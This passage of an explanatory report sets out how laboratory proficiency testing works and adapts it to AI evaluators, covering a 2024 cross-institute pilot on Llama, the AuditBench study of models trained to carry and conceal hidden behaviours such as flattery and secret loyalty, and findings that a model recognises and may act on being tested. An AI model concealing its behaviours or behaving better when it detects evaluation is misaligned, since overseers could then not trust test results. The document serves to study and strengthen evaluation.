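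Few of the mistakes had much to do with virology. The table shows how many times CDC deducted points for each kind of mistake, and one laboratory could make several.

| Kind of error | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the test, such as choosing the wrong dye | 26 | 13 |
| Reading the machine's curves | 17 | 5 |
| Running the machine with the wrong program | 9 | 5 |
| Reporting the wrong virus or leaving one out | 11 | 17 |
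| Not following the required sequence of tests | 7 | 8 |
| Reporting late | 2 | 3 |

The instructions in each kit explain the dyes and machine settings, so a careful supervisor could have prevented many of these errors. Since 2023 the network has required a senior scientist to supervise. Laboratories had the most trouble with two samples that contained no specific virus they could identify. One had signs of poliovirus but not enough to identify a type, so the right answer was "indeterminate". The other contained no poliovirus or related virus. Nine laboratories got these wrong, perhaps because people expect to find something in a test sample.

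The results are good, but the test was fairly easy in one respect, because CDC could not use very weak samples. Some of its own tests do not reliably detect small amounts of virus. The mix of samples also hardly changed between the two years, so part of the improvement could come from familiarity with it. CDC designs the kit, prepares the panel and marks the answers, so a high score shows that a laboratory uses the kit properly but gives little evidence about whether the kit would miss a new strain.

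A pass also goes out of date. All 16 African laboratories passed in 2021, and three of the 16 failed a year later.

### Turning an error into a score

Scoring by points works well when the answer is the name of a virus. When the answer is a number, such as the amount of glucose in blood, nearly every laboratory will be a little off, so the organizer has to decide how large an error to accept. Standard 13528 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) sets out the usual methods, and *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet from Eurachem, a European network of chemists, explains them more briefly.

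Take a sample with an assigned value of 5.0 millimoles of glucose per litre. A laboratory reports 5.5. The organizer thinks that competent laboratories' results should have a standard deviation of about 0.2, which ISO calls the standard deviation for proficiency assessment. The laboratory states its own standard uncertainty as 0.1, and the uncertainty of the assigned value is 0.05. In the formulas below,

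- x is the laboratory's result (5.5) and A is the assigned value (5.0);
- σ is the standard deviation for proficiency assessment (0.2);
- u(x) and u(A) are the standard uncertainties of the result (0.1) and of the assigned value (0.05);
- U(x) and U(A) are the expanded uncertainties, usually twice the standard ones (0.2 and 0.1), which give a range of about 95% confidence.

| Score | Formula | Usual limits, ignoring the sign | This laboratory |
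|---|---|---|---|
| z | (x − A) / σ | Up to 2 is acceptable, between 2 and 3 is a warning, 3 or more calls for action | 2.5 |
| zeta (ζ) | (x − A) / √(u(x)² + u(A)²) | Same as for z | 4.5 |
| Eₙ | (x − A) / √(U(x)² + U(A)²) | Below 1 is acceptable | 2.2 |

The z score compares the laboratory's error with what the organizer will tolerate, and here it is high enough for a warning. If competent laboratories' results follow a normal curve, about one in 20 will have a z score beyond 2 by chance, but only about one in 370 beyond 3. A score of 2.5 is therefore reason to investigate, and by 3 there is reason to fix something.

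The zeta score compares the error with the uncertainty that the laboratory claimed. This laboratory claimed an uncertainty of about 0.1 and was wrong by 0.5, so it does very badly. Had it claimed 0.3, the same result would have given an acceptable zeta score of 1.6, though the z score would still have been 2.5. A laboratory can therefore improve its zeta score by claiming a larger uncertainty, and an organizer who relies on zeta alone may pass laboratories that report their uncertainty honestly but are too imprecise to be useful. The Eₙ number makes the same comparison with expanded uncertainties, and is common among laboratories that calibrate instruments. If both expanded uncertainties are twice the standard ones, Eₙ is half of zeta.

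The organizer is sometimes also unsure of the right answer. When this uncertainty, u(A), is more than 0.3 times σ, Eurachem advises replacing σ in the z score with √(σ² + u(A)²), which makes the score more lenient. In the example, u(A) is just below the threshold of 0.06, so σ needs no adjustment.

The choice of σ affects which laboratories pass. An organizer can calculate it from the spread of the participants' results, but then a round full of careless laboratories produces a large σ, and they pass. With a σ of 0.4, the laboratory in the example would pass easily, with a z score of 1.25. ISO prefers a fixed σ based on what the measurement is for. An error of 0.5 that could change a patient's treatment can still do harm when many laboratories make it.

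### Where the right answer comes from

The best way to know what is in a sample is to prepare it from known ingredients. An organizer can weigh a known amount of glucose into a solution, or start from a certified reference material, whose maker guarantees its composition within a stated uncertainty. The polio panels work on this principle. If nobody can prepare a realistic sample this way, the organizer can ask one very good laboratory to measure an existing sample, or take a consensus of several expert laboratories. The cheapest method is to use a consensus of the participants' own results, such as their median.

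A consensus needs many participants. The *IUPAC/CITAC Guide* (Kuselman and Fajgelj, 2010) recommends certified reference materials instead of a consensus for schemes with fewer than 30 participants. A network serving only a handful of small jurisdictions would be well below that number.

Even in a large group, the median can be wrong if most laboratories share the same error. Suppose 20 laboratories measure the glucose sample, whose true value is 5.0. Fourteen use the same model of analyser, which reads 0.5 too high, so they report 5.5. The other six correctly report 5.0. The median is 5.5, so the 14 laboratories get perfect z scores of 0, while the six accurate ones get −2.5 and a warning. A manager at one of the six might then adjust an instrument that was working correctly.

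The sample itself can distort test results. New York State sent its laboratories liquid and freeze-dried samples to measure creatine kinase, an enzyme that damaged muscle releases into the blood. Rej reports that the results for the liquid sample formed a single peak around 149 units per litre. With the freeze-dried sample, the same methods produced two peaks and an average of 122. Chemists call this a matrix effect, meaning that something in the material around the substance, often a result of processing, affects some methods more than others. When results form two peaks, their average can fall between the peaks, where hardly any laboratory's result lies.

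American organizers mostly deal with matrix effects by peer grouping, which means comparing each laboratory only with others that use the same method. This is fair to a laboratory whose analyser misreads freeze-dried serum but works well on patients' blood. But it also hides the error of an analyser that misreads both, because the laboratories using it will agree with each other.

The College of American Pathologists tried to separate the two problems in 1994 by sending 700 laboratories fresh frozen serum along with its ordinary test samples. Fresh serum is close to what laboratories receive from patients, so an error on it suggests a badly calibrated method. Subtracting that error from the error on the ordinary samples leaves the matrix effect. If a group of analysers reads 8% high on the ordinary samples and 1% high on fresh serum, processing probably accounts for seven of the eight points.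 The study cost about $150,000, which Eckfeldt says made the College's board very hesitant to approve another.

In about 1993 the College also began grading glucose against a single true value, allowing an error of 10% either way. A marketing executive at a large manufacturer thought this penalized the firm's method unfairly and urged all its American customers to leave the College's programme. The College's president wrote to the firm's chief executive to suggest a more constructive approach, but by about 1998 the College had gone back to peer-group grading for most government-regulated tests. It then tried giving laboratories two grades, a peer-group grade for the regulators and a stricter grade against the true value for the laboratory's own education. Some regulators began punishing laboratories for poor educational grades, and most of the College's committees dropped those grades in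 early 2002.

Eckfeldt's account comes from inside the College. Many of the College's experts sincerely believed that grading against true values was unfair when the samples had been processed. They had some reason to, because some laboratories had adjusted their instruments to match test samples, which made their patients' results worse. Even so, the College gave up a check on accuracy partly because a company's customers could leave.

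When American laboratories disagree too much for a consensus, the organizer does not grade the sample, and every laboratory gets an artificial score of 100%. A hospital manager who sees only the score would mistake it for a real result. CMS warns that it does not reflect actual performance and tells laboratories to check their accuracy some other way.

### When a laboratory knows it is a test

Most proficiency tests are open, meaning the laboratory knows which samples are the test. American law has long required laboratories to treat these samples the same way as patients' samples. CMS specifies that the usual staff must test them on the usual machine, the usual number of times.

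Laboratories are tempted to take more care with test samples than with ordinary ones. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that measure a test sample several times and report the average, though they measure ordinary samples once. Averaging four independent measurements halves the random error, so the score overstates the accuracy of the results patients get. Anecdotally, some laboratories also stop their other work and recalibrate their instruments for the test.

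In a blind test, the organizer disguises the sample as an ordinary one. *Crisis in drug testing*, a CDC study that Hansen, Caudill and Boone published in 1985, covered 13 laboratories that screened urine for methadone clinics. Their error rates ranged from 11% to 94% on disguised samples that contained barbiturates, and from 19% to 100% on those with amphetamines. The researchers concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests. Price competition may have contributed to the errors, since the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that drug-testing laboratories' fight for market share could hurt quality.

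In a more direct comparison, Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988, *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*) sent urine samples both openly and blind to 50 commercial laboratories. The laboratories missed more drugs in the blind samples. All 50 had volunteered, so they were probably better than average.

In other fields the difference is much smaller. Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) compared open and blind samples in *Evaluation of blood lead proficiency testing* and found that some laboratories did better on the open ones, but seldom by enough to matter to a patient. In New York, inspectors brought blood gas samples on unannounced visits, leaving laboratories no time to replace an electrode or recalibrate. Laboratories averaged 87.6% on these samples and 91.6% on mailed ones. Rej adds that giving test samples special treatment can backfire, because staff who depart from their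 routine make new mistakes.

New York also tried a cheaper check that didn't require disguising samples. During annual visits, inspectors took part of two blood samples that the laboratory had already tested for patients, and the state's own laboratory measured them again by a reference method. Across more than 200 laboratories, 88% of the cholesterol results were within 10% of the reference value, against about 85% in the ordinary proficiency test. For theophylline, an asthma drug, every laboratory rated substandard in the proficiency test also did substandard routine work, but so did about 6% of the laboratories that had passed. An open test can be a good guide to everyday work, at least for a simple chemical measurement on a machine. It is probably a worse guide where the work is hurried or depends on judgement, though these few studies aren't enough to be sure.

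Forensic laboratories rely heavily on judgement, for example when an examiner compares two fingerprints. A 2009 report by the US National Academy of Sciences recommended blind tests for them. *Blind testing in firearms* explains that open tests differ from real cases in packaging and paperwork, and that researchers have criticized them as too easy. The Houston Forensic Science Center now runs blind tests in six of its sections, including drugs, firearms and fingerprints, in addition to the annual open tests it needs for accreditation. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff first studied how each kind of evidence normally arrives, so that the invented cases would look real.

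This takes work, including inventing a plausible patient or crime for every sample, and few organizers could do it for every laboratory in every round. Parsons and colleagues suggest occasional blind tests, which may discourage special treatment of test samples. A laboratory that gets one disguised sample a year, without knowing when, has some reason to be careful all year.

### Sending the test to another laboratory

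A laboratory can also cheat by asking another laboratory for the answer. The score then describes the other laboratory, and patients of the first one have no protection at all. American law forbids a laboratory to send its test samples anywhere else. Until 2012 the penalty for doing so intentionally was automatic: the laboratory lost its certificate, and its owner and operator could not own or run another for two years. Congress then gave the government some discretion, and CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing (PT) Referral Categories* (2017) sets out three levels of penalty:

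- A laboratory that reports another laboratory's results as its own, or that refers test samples for a second time within about two inspection cycles, loses its certificate for at least a year. Its operator may not run a laboratory for at least a year, and the same usually goes for its owner. There may also be a fine.
- A laboratory that gets the other's results before the deadline but reports its own faces suspension or limits on its certificate, a fine, and a compulsory plan of correction that includes staff training.
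- A laboratory that gets the other's results only after the deadline faces a fine and a plan of correction.

Laboratories can also break the rules without meaning any harm. Many routinely send samples that screen positive for HIV to another laboratory for confirmation. If a technician does this with a proficiency testing sample, it counts as improper referral even if the laboratory's written procedure calls for it, although CMS may treat a first offense more leniently. The technician should write "would refer" on the form instead of sending the sample. Staff also may not discuss their results with another laboratory before the deadline. A laboratory that receives another laboratory's proficiency testing sample must report it to the authorities and not test it.

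The ban ensures that the score reflects the laboratory's own work. But a small laboratory that sends most of its difficult samples abroad is scored only on its own first step, not on the packing, the journey, the reference laboratory's work or the report that comes back. Samoa's dengue samples ran into trouble on the journey, which an ordinary proficiency test would not have checked. A disguised sample could test the whole process if the organizer and the regulator agreed beforehand that the laboratory may send it on like any other.

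## Proficiency testing for AI evaluators

In October and November 2024, the AI institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore put the same questions to the same AI model and compared scores. They did not intend this as a proficiency test. Each team knew what it was testing, the teams talked every week, and they had no assigned value to score their results against. But comparing the results exposed a fault that none of them had noticed alone.

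The model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the network was then called, published the results for its first meeting. Two of the tests were well-known public ones. GSM8K consists of school mathematics word problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading, and some of its questions have no answer in the passage, so a model loses marks if it makes one up. Both tests were probably too easy to separate the best models even then, but the members wanted to learn about testing rather than assess Llama.

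| Institute | GSM8K, % right | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score in % | Set-up for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, then 96.2 after debugging | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, prescriptive instructions |

### How Singapore's score rose by six points

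On GSM8K, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to output parsing and token limits.

Output parsing extracts the final answer from a model's reply. Suppose the right answer is 18 and the reply ends "so she earns $18 from 9 eggs". A program that takes the last number will record 9 and mark the reply wrong. A token limit caps the number of words or pieces of words in a reply, and a model that reasons at length can hit the cap before it reaches an answer.

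With the settings aligned, Singapore's GSM8K score for Llama rose to 96.2%. The increase was equivalent to about 83 of the 1,319 problems in the usual test set, though Llama was no better at arithmetic than before. Like the wrong dyes and machine programs in the polio laboratories, the mismatched settings were a mistake anyone could have made.

An organizer could have caught the error in Singapore's first result with a z score. If the assigned value is 95.6, halfway between the British and American scores, and the standard deviation for proficiency assessment is 2 points, that result gets a z score of (89.9 − 95.6) / 2 = −2.85, which is a warning just short of the limit for action. Singapore's corrected result gets 0.3, Britain's gets −0.4, and the American result gets 0.4.

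Both inputs are only illustrations. A standard deviation of two points is generous for a test this easy, and with one point instead, the first result would get −5.7. The assigned value is also weak because it is a consensus of only two institutes, which can share a fault. Kuselman and Fajgelj would want at least 30.

### What ± 0.6 means

Britain and the US differed by 1.6 points on GSM8K. Whether that is a large difference depends on what the ± figures mean, which the Network did not define but which can be inferred. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the British score this gives √(0.948 × 0.052 / 1,319), or 0.6 points, and for the American one 0.5. The same formula roughly reproduces the figures for SQuAD 2.0, which usually has 11,873 questions, so the ± is almost certainly one standard error.

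The difference is 1.6 / √(0.6² + 0.5²), or 2.05 combined standard errors. As a zeta score, this is just inside the warning zone. Calculating the Eₙ number requires doubling both uncertainties first, which gives 1.02, a fail just over the limit of 1. But if ± is undefined, a reader could take it for an expanded uncertainty, skip the doubling, and get an Eₙ of 2.05, making a borderline result look like a clear failure.

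The figure of 2.05 may understate how strongly the two results disagree, because the formula treats the scores as coming from separate samples of questions, when both teams presumably used the same ones. In that case, the comparison should rest on the questions that one run got right and the other got wrong. The British run got about 69 wrong and the American run about 48. If both missed the same 40, the British run alone missed 29 and the American run alone missed eight. If the two set-ups were equally good, those 37 should split about evenly, and a split of 29 to eight is about 3.5 standard errors from even. If the two runs had missed entirely different questions, the figure would be only 1.9. Determining which figure is closer to the truth would require both runs' answers to each question.

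### Three defensible scores on one reading test

Chance cannot explain the differences between the countries' scores on SQuAD 2.0. The US score was 9.4 points above Britain's, and the combined standard error is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, so the gap is about 19 standard errors. Singapore did not report an uncertainty, but if its standard error was also about 0.4, its score was seven standard errors from Britain's and ten from the US score. Testing on more questions would have reduced the standard errors but not closed the gaps.

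Here the institutes deliberately prompted the model differently to see how much it mattered, and the US team spent extra time improving its prompts for this test. Better prompts can raise the F1 score considerably. F1 combines precision and recall, and on a reading test it rewards words shared with a reference answer. If the reference is "in 1912" and the model replies "It sank in 1912", the reply contains both reference words (recall of 1), but only half of its words are in the reference (precision of 0.5). F1 is then 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.67. An instruction to copy the shortest phrase that answers the question would raise this to 1 without the model understanding the passage any better.

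The three scores measure different things, roughly how well Llama reads with little help, with examples, and with careful prompting. Grading them against their median would therefore be a mistake. With a standard deviation of 2, Singapore would get a perfect 0, while Britain would get −2.1 and the US 2.6 because they chose different methods. The members suggested reporting a spread of scores across several prompting strategies, which is useful to researchers. The pensions regulator needs only the score with the instructions that the local firm has actually written.

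Only the US ran the pilot's third test, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages, so there were no other countries' results to compare with. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages with less written material online, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the American team had supplied worked reasoning examples in English for every language, and members thought native speakers could help write better ones. Part of the gap may therefore come from the test, and a country with a small language should be slow to accept such a score from abroad, whether good or bad.

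### Models with planted flaws

The closest AI equivalent of weighing glucose into a solution is to train a model to have a particular flaw.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from a smaller Llama, with 70 billion parameters. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations, giving in to the user, and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. The models often revealed the behaviour when asked, which would have made the search too easy, so the researchers also trained them to hide it, again in two ways, giving four models for each behaviour.

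The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another AI model judged any of the ten guesses to be right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every target with every set of tools.

| Tools given to the agent | Runs that found the behaviour |
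|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the target to continue, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus control over the opening words of the target's replies, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from an automated auditing program called Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus an adjustment of the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

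An organizer can learn a lot from the variation behind these averages. With the best tool, the agent found over 80% of the behaviours planted with documents, but improved only modestly on those planted with demonstrations. A scheme that made all its samples the same way might therefore test little more than familiarity with that method. The tools also differed in which behaviours they helped the agent find. With ordinary chat, the agent identified a model with strong views on animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and one that gave in to users in 17. With Petri's summaries, the figures were 37 and 41.

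Some tools produced clear evidence when the researchers tried them separately, but the agent used them too little, could not tell the useful output from the noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion. Tools that read a model's internal workings raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models and made almost no difference on a harder one. A small evaluator might take some comfort that the best results needed no access to the model's internals. It might also hesitate to spend its budget on tools its staff have not practised with.

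The percentages come from one inexpensive agent working under tight limits. A human team with three weeks, or one of the much stronger models now available, could do far better. Ten guesses is generous, though, and a regulator could do little with a list of ten possible flaws. The experiment also did not measure false alarms, because all 56 models had a flaw to find.

Reference material needs checking before use, which is harder for models than for glucose. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models by criteria fixed in advance. On prompts meant to trigger its flaw, a model had to show the flaw more than half the time. It also had to show it more often than an unmodified model, Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Only seven of the 13 passed.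 The paper's own method of exposing hidden behaviour, which retrains a limited number of a model's parameters, then worked on all seven. Sheshadri and colleagues had found the planted behaviour in all their Llama models, but they used a lower standard, requiring only that a model show the behaviour more strongly than Llama did without the training.

If an organizer had sent out the six that failed, it could have marked teams down for missing flaws that were hardly there.

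The organizer can more easily plant a flaw in a chatbot by changing its documents or instructions instead of the model itself. For example, the organizer can put last year's retirement age into a document the chatbot consults, or delete the instruction to refer hard cases to a human. The organizer then knows exactly what caused the fault, but still has to check that it shows up in the answers.

### One round of a possible scheme

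A regional laboratory and a dozen small evaluation teams could check each other's competence in three rounds a year, each with the parts below. The numbers are illustrative, and the organizer would have to adjust them after a trial.

| Part | Sample | What the team reports | Basis for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | A frozen model and 500 unpublished questions, with prompts and settings fixed | A percentage and its uncertainty | Distance from the organizer's own result |
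| Elicitation | The same model and 500 other questions, with free choice of prompts | The best result it can get | Share of the best known result that the team reaches |
| Search | Four chatbots with a planted flaw and one without | The flaw and the evidence, or "none found" | Points lost for missed flaws and false alarms |
| Conclusion | A page on how an office means to use one of the chatbots | Whether it is fit for that use, and why | Experts' view of whether the evidence supports the answer |

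"Frozen" means that every team uses identical files. The organizer can publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters them. Before the round, the organizer runs the measurement part itself, say 20 times. If the runs average 80.0% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the assigned value is 80.0%, with a standard uncertainty of 0.8/√20, or about 0.2 points. A reasonable standard deviation for proficiency assessment would be 1 point. A team that reports 77% then gets a z score of −3 and has to look for the cause.

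That is reasonable because all the teams use the same questions, so their results can differ only through set-up and variation between runs. A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.8 points, but that error comes from the choice of questions. Teams should state both uncertainties, because a regulator who wants to know how the chatbot will handle next month's questions needs the larger one.

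The scheme scores the conclusion separately because a correct number can lead to a bad decision. A team might correctly measure a chatbot's accuracy at 94% and pass it without noticing that nearly all the errors are in answers about widows. ISO's standard on the statistics of proficiency testing covers qualitative findings as well as measurements, so an organizer would not have to invent this kind of scoring from scratch.

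Each team would also submit its logs. The International Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, already asks evaluators to keep them. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the model's inputs and outputs, the record of any AI judge's marking, the model version and provider, the exact code version, and all settings. With these, a reviewer could have spotted Singapore's truncated answers in an afternoon. Reviewers can also see from the logs when a team got the right answer for a bad reason, as CDC's reviewers can from a polio laboratory's raw files.

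One round gives little information about a middling team. Suppose a team passes the search part by finding at least three of the four flaws. If it finds each flaw 90% of the time, it passes 95% of rounds. At 58%, the best rate in AuditBench, it passes 44% of rounds, and at 35.5%, the rate with ordinary chat, it passes 13%. If the organizer requires at least two passes in a year of three rounds, the chances of meeting that requirement are 99%, 41% and 5%. These figures assume that all flaws are equally hard to find and that finding one does not make another easier to find. AuditBench gives reason to doubt the first assumption. Organizers should at least vary the flaws and recipes from round to round.

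The test can also follow the polio network in giving teams different selections of samples and offering a second set to those that fail. The AuditBench models would make good practice material but a poor test, because the models and their training data are public.

The organizer could also disguise a sample as an ordinary application. With the regulator's agreement, it could submit a chatbot with a planted flaw for approval under the name of an invented firm. This would show whether the two technical staff ask the regional laboratory for help and understand its reply.

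### Where a model differs from a blood sample

Hosted models are less stable than frozen blood samples, partly because the company can update them. Two companies that offer the same model may also run it differently, for example by storing its numbers less precisely to save money, and NAAIMES warns that this can materially change what the model can do. Answers can vary even at the setting that should remove randomness, because of how the provider groups requests for processing.

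Results can also depend on how evaluators access a model. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 questions on bias and safety to the same OpenAI model through ChatGPT's website and through the interface that programmers use (the API). They asked each question three times, with and without web search, and collected all 4,812 responses within a week to limit any drift. Accuracy differed by only two or three points between the website and the API, but turning on web search lowered it by up to eight points. In the worst case, 21% of questions got inconsistent answers over the three runs. An evaluator who tests a chatbot by asking its underlying model each question once through the API could miss all of these effects.

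Downloadable models largely solve the problem for the measurement part of a proficiency test. When the product is a hosted model, the best available approach is to record the version, repeat each question, and put a fixed set of marker questions at the start and end of the test. If the answers to the marker questions shift more than usual, something has probably changed during the test, and the evaluator should ask the company about it before trusting the other results.

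Once test questions are public, developers may train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score may then reflect memory. This problem does not arise with blood samples in laboratory testing. The usual solution is to keep the questions secret. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a new service from the US standards agency that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with image analysis. But the provider of a hosted model receives every question an evaluator sends, so an organizer should write new questions for each round and move old ones to the practice set.

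The three SQuAD scores showed how much results depend on elicitation. NAAIMES therefore separates how evaluators mark answers from how they obtain them. Evaluators should always mark every model's answers the same way. They should also use the same prompts and settings when comparing models under equal conditions, but may vary them when trying to find out the most each model can do. The measurement and elicitation parts of the scheme follow this distinction.

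Evaluators who adjust their prompts also have to avoid tuning them on the questions used for the final score. NAAIMES calls such tuning one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Its rule of thumb is to use two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the reported result. A small regulator testing the chatbot as the firm sells it has no reason to improve the prompts, so it can keep nearly all its questions for the result. With 200 questions from the phone line and 90% correct, the standard error would be about 2.1 points. Under the NAAIMES split, the regulator might have only 46 questions left for the final score, and the standard error would be 4.4 points.

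The hardest difference to deal with is that a model may recognize a test. A clinic's laboratory sometimes took extra care when it knew a urine sample came from an organizer. In AI testing, the model takes the place of the sample, and it can also behave differently when it recognizes a test. The UK institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, considered whether it was under evaluation.

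A model may consider whether it is being tested without acting on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses figures from Anthropic that come closer to showing whether models do act on it. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, signs inside Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. That objection seems fair, because without such an estimate a reader can't tell how much to discount a good result. Looking for awareness in a model's written reasoning is not enough either. As NAAIMES points out, a model may recognize a test without writing that it does, and researchers do not yet know how to measure this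 well.

In the meantime, evaluators can run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the behaviour. They can also make the test look more like ordinary use, though this took a lot of resources in the experiments on realism described earlier. Finally, they can give good behaviour in an obvious test less weight than bad behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to count undesired behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning suggests that it took the situation for a simulation.

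A proficiency test could include this problem among its planted flaws. The organizer would train a chatbot to answer carefully when a prompt looks like a test, and carelessly otherwise. Teams would have a chance of finding the flaw only if they used real questions instead of stiff, exam-like ones. The risk is smaller for the pensions regulator than for an institute testing dangerous capabilities, because the regulator's questions are copied from real calls to the office's phone line and so look like real use.

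### What the institutes agreed on in 2026, and what they left open

In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the country's AI institute and part of NIST, issued draft guidance on testing language models with benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge, and CAISI asked for comments by the end of March. The International Network published its points of agreement in February, and NIST said they reflected much of CAISI's work. The Network's July guidance for outside evaluators still built on the draft.

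Several of the February points seem to respond to the 2024 pilot, although the Network does not say so. According to AISI, they include giving uncertainty estimates, describing each evaluation separately, and reporting what elicitation was used. The July guidance also recommends small trial runs before a full one, several attempts at each question, and a check of AI judges against human markers on a representative sample. Under the guidance, evaluators should also compare early results with the developer's published scores, to catch a model that the provider is running badly. This comparison could also have caught Singapore's fault. A proficiency test needs a numerical threshold for discrepancies, but the guidance recommends investigating "substantial" ones without defining how large those are.

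NIST has also published a statistical method that could help an organizer choose one. NIST AI 800-3 applies generalized linear mixed models to the scores of 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks. Roughly speaking, the method treats each question as having its own difficulty. In many cases, it measures the uncertainty of a score more precisely than the usual techniques. It requires results for each question, which is another reason to collect logs.

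The members have not agreed on how much evaluators should disclose. Canada's institute argues for openness in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, but would withhold some material, such as data on dangerous weapons and details that could contaminate later tests, according to AISI. Proficiency tests have a milder version of this conflict, because teams want to see the questions they got wrong and the organizer wants to reuse them. Members also have not settled how uniform reports should be, or what an evaluator with little money should do first. NAAIMES even leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test, using less computing, counts as good practice, which small jurisdictions probably need to know more than anyone.

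The largest gap is that the July guidance covers only automated tests of what models can do, using existing questions. It leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave, tests of safeguards and of agents, the writing of new tests, and the interpretation of results. Two parts of the scheme above, searching for planted flaws and drawing a conclusion, therefore have no agreed method. The Singapore institute has made a start on testing whole products in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026). The Network's next guidance will concentrate on agents, which some members had already tested together in 2025, but guidance on interpreting results would have been more useful to a regulator assessing a pensions chatbot.

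## Accreditation, and how several countries can share one accreditation body

A team that passes every part of the scheme above could still test last month's version of the chatbot, lose the insurance office's files or ignore a complaint about its marking. Accreditation is meant to deal with these everyday failings. The accreditation body inspects the whole organization, then publishes a list of the tests it considers the laboratory competent to do.

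### Who accredits the accreditation bodies

Most testing laboratories work to ISO/IEC 17025, a standard that ISO publishes with the International Electrotechnical Commission. Medical laboratories use a related standard, ISO 15189, which also covers matters such as advice to doctors. IAS's *ISO/IEC Standard 17025*, a guide from an American accreditation body, explains that assessors look at a laboratory's management and technical competence. Technical competence includes staff, methods, equipment, the validity of results and metrological traceability, which is a chain of calibrations connecting each instrument to a recognized reference.

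An AI testing laboratory would have trouble with traceability, because there is no standard unit of truthfulness. The closest substitute is probably a frozen model with a well-established score on a fixed set of questions. A laboratory that runs it every month and gets the usual score has some evidence that its set-up still works.

Accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and check each other against it. A team from other countries' bodies visits, reads files and watches assessors at work. A body that passes can join a mutual recognition arrangement, whose members treat each other's accreditations as equivalent.

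Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran a worldwide arrangement for laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran another for organizations that certify companies and products. The two voted in 2019 to combine and founded Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated in 2024, according to ANAB's *The Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. The new organization took over their work on 1 January 2026, according to APAC's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaces IAF and ILAC*. Regional groups such as APAC, which covers Asia and the Pacific, continue under it.

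NATA's *Why Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated matters* (2026) says that a single arrangement will cover everything the two old ones did. IAF (2026) promised that membership and scopes would continue, and UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, told its customers to keep using the old marks until the new one was ready. A regulator may therefore see an old mark or the new one on a test report for some time.

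Accreditation bodies evaluate one another, with no authority above them. Each body may later have to judge the bodies that judged it, which gives them all a reason to be lenient. But each also has a reason to be strict, because it has to accept the certificates of any incompetent body it helps admit. The records of one southern African body suggest that the evaluation visits are at least more than a formality.

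### What happens in an assessment

That body is the Southern African Development Community Accreditation Services (SADCAS), which 14 countries share. SADCAS (2026) describes its procedure in a newsletter, and it would need little change for an AI laboratory. Suppose the regional laboratory testing the pensions chatbot applies for accreditation.

The laboratory first defines its scope, the list of tests for which it wants accreditation. It sends this list to SADCAS with an application form and its quality manual, which describes how the laboratory works. SADCAS checks that nothing is missing and reviews the documents. The laboratory can then ask for a pre-assessment, a trial visit to find out whether it is ready.

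In the initial assessment, a team visits the laboratory and examines everything in the scope. Assessors watch staff do real tests, which they call witnessing. In a "vertical" assessment, they pick one finished report and trace it back through every step. For a chatbot report from March, they would ask which version the laboratory tested, who wrote the questions, how the staff member who marked question 41 had been trained, and where the original answers are. They would also check proficiency test results and what the laboratory did about the bad ones.

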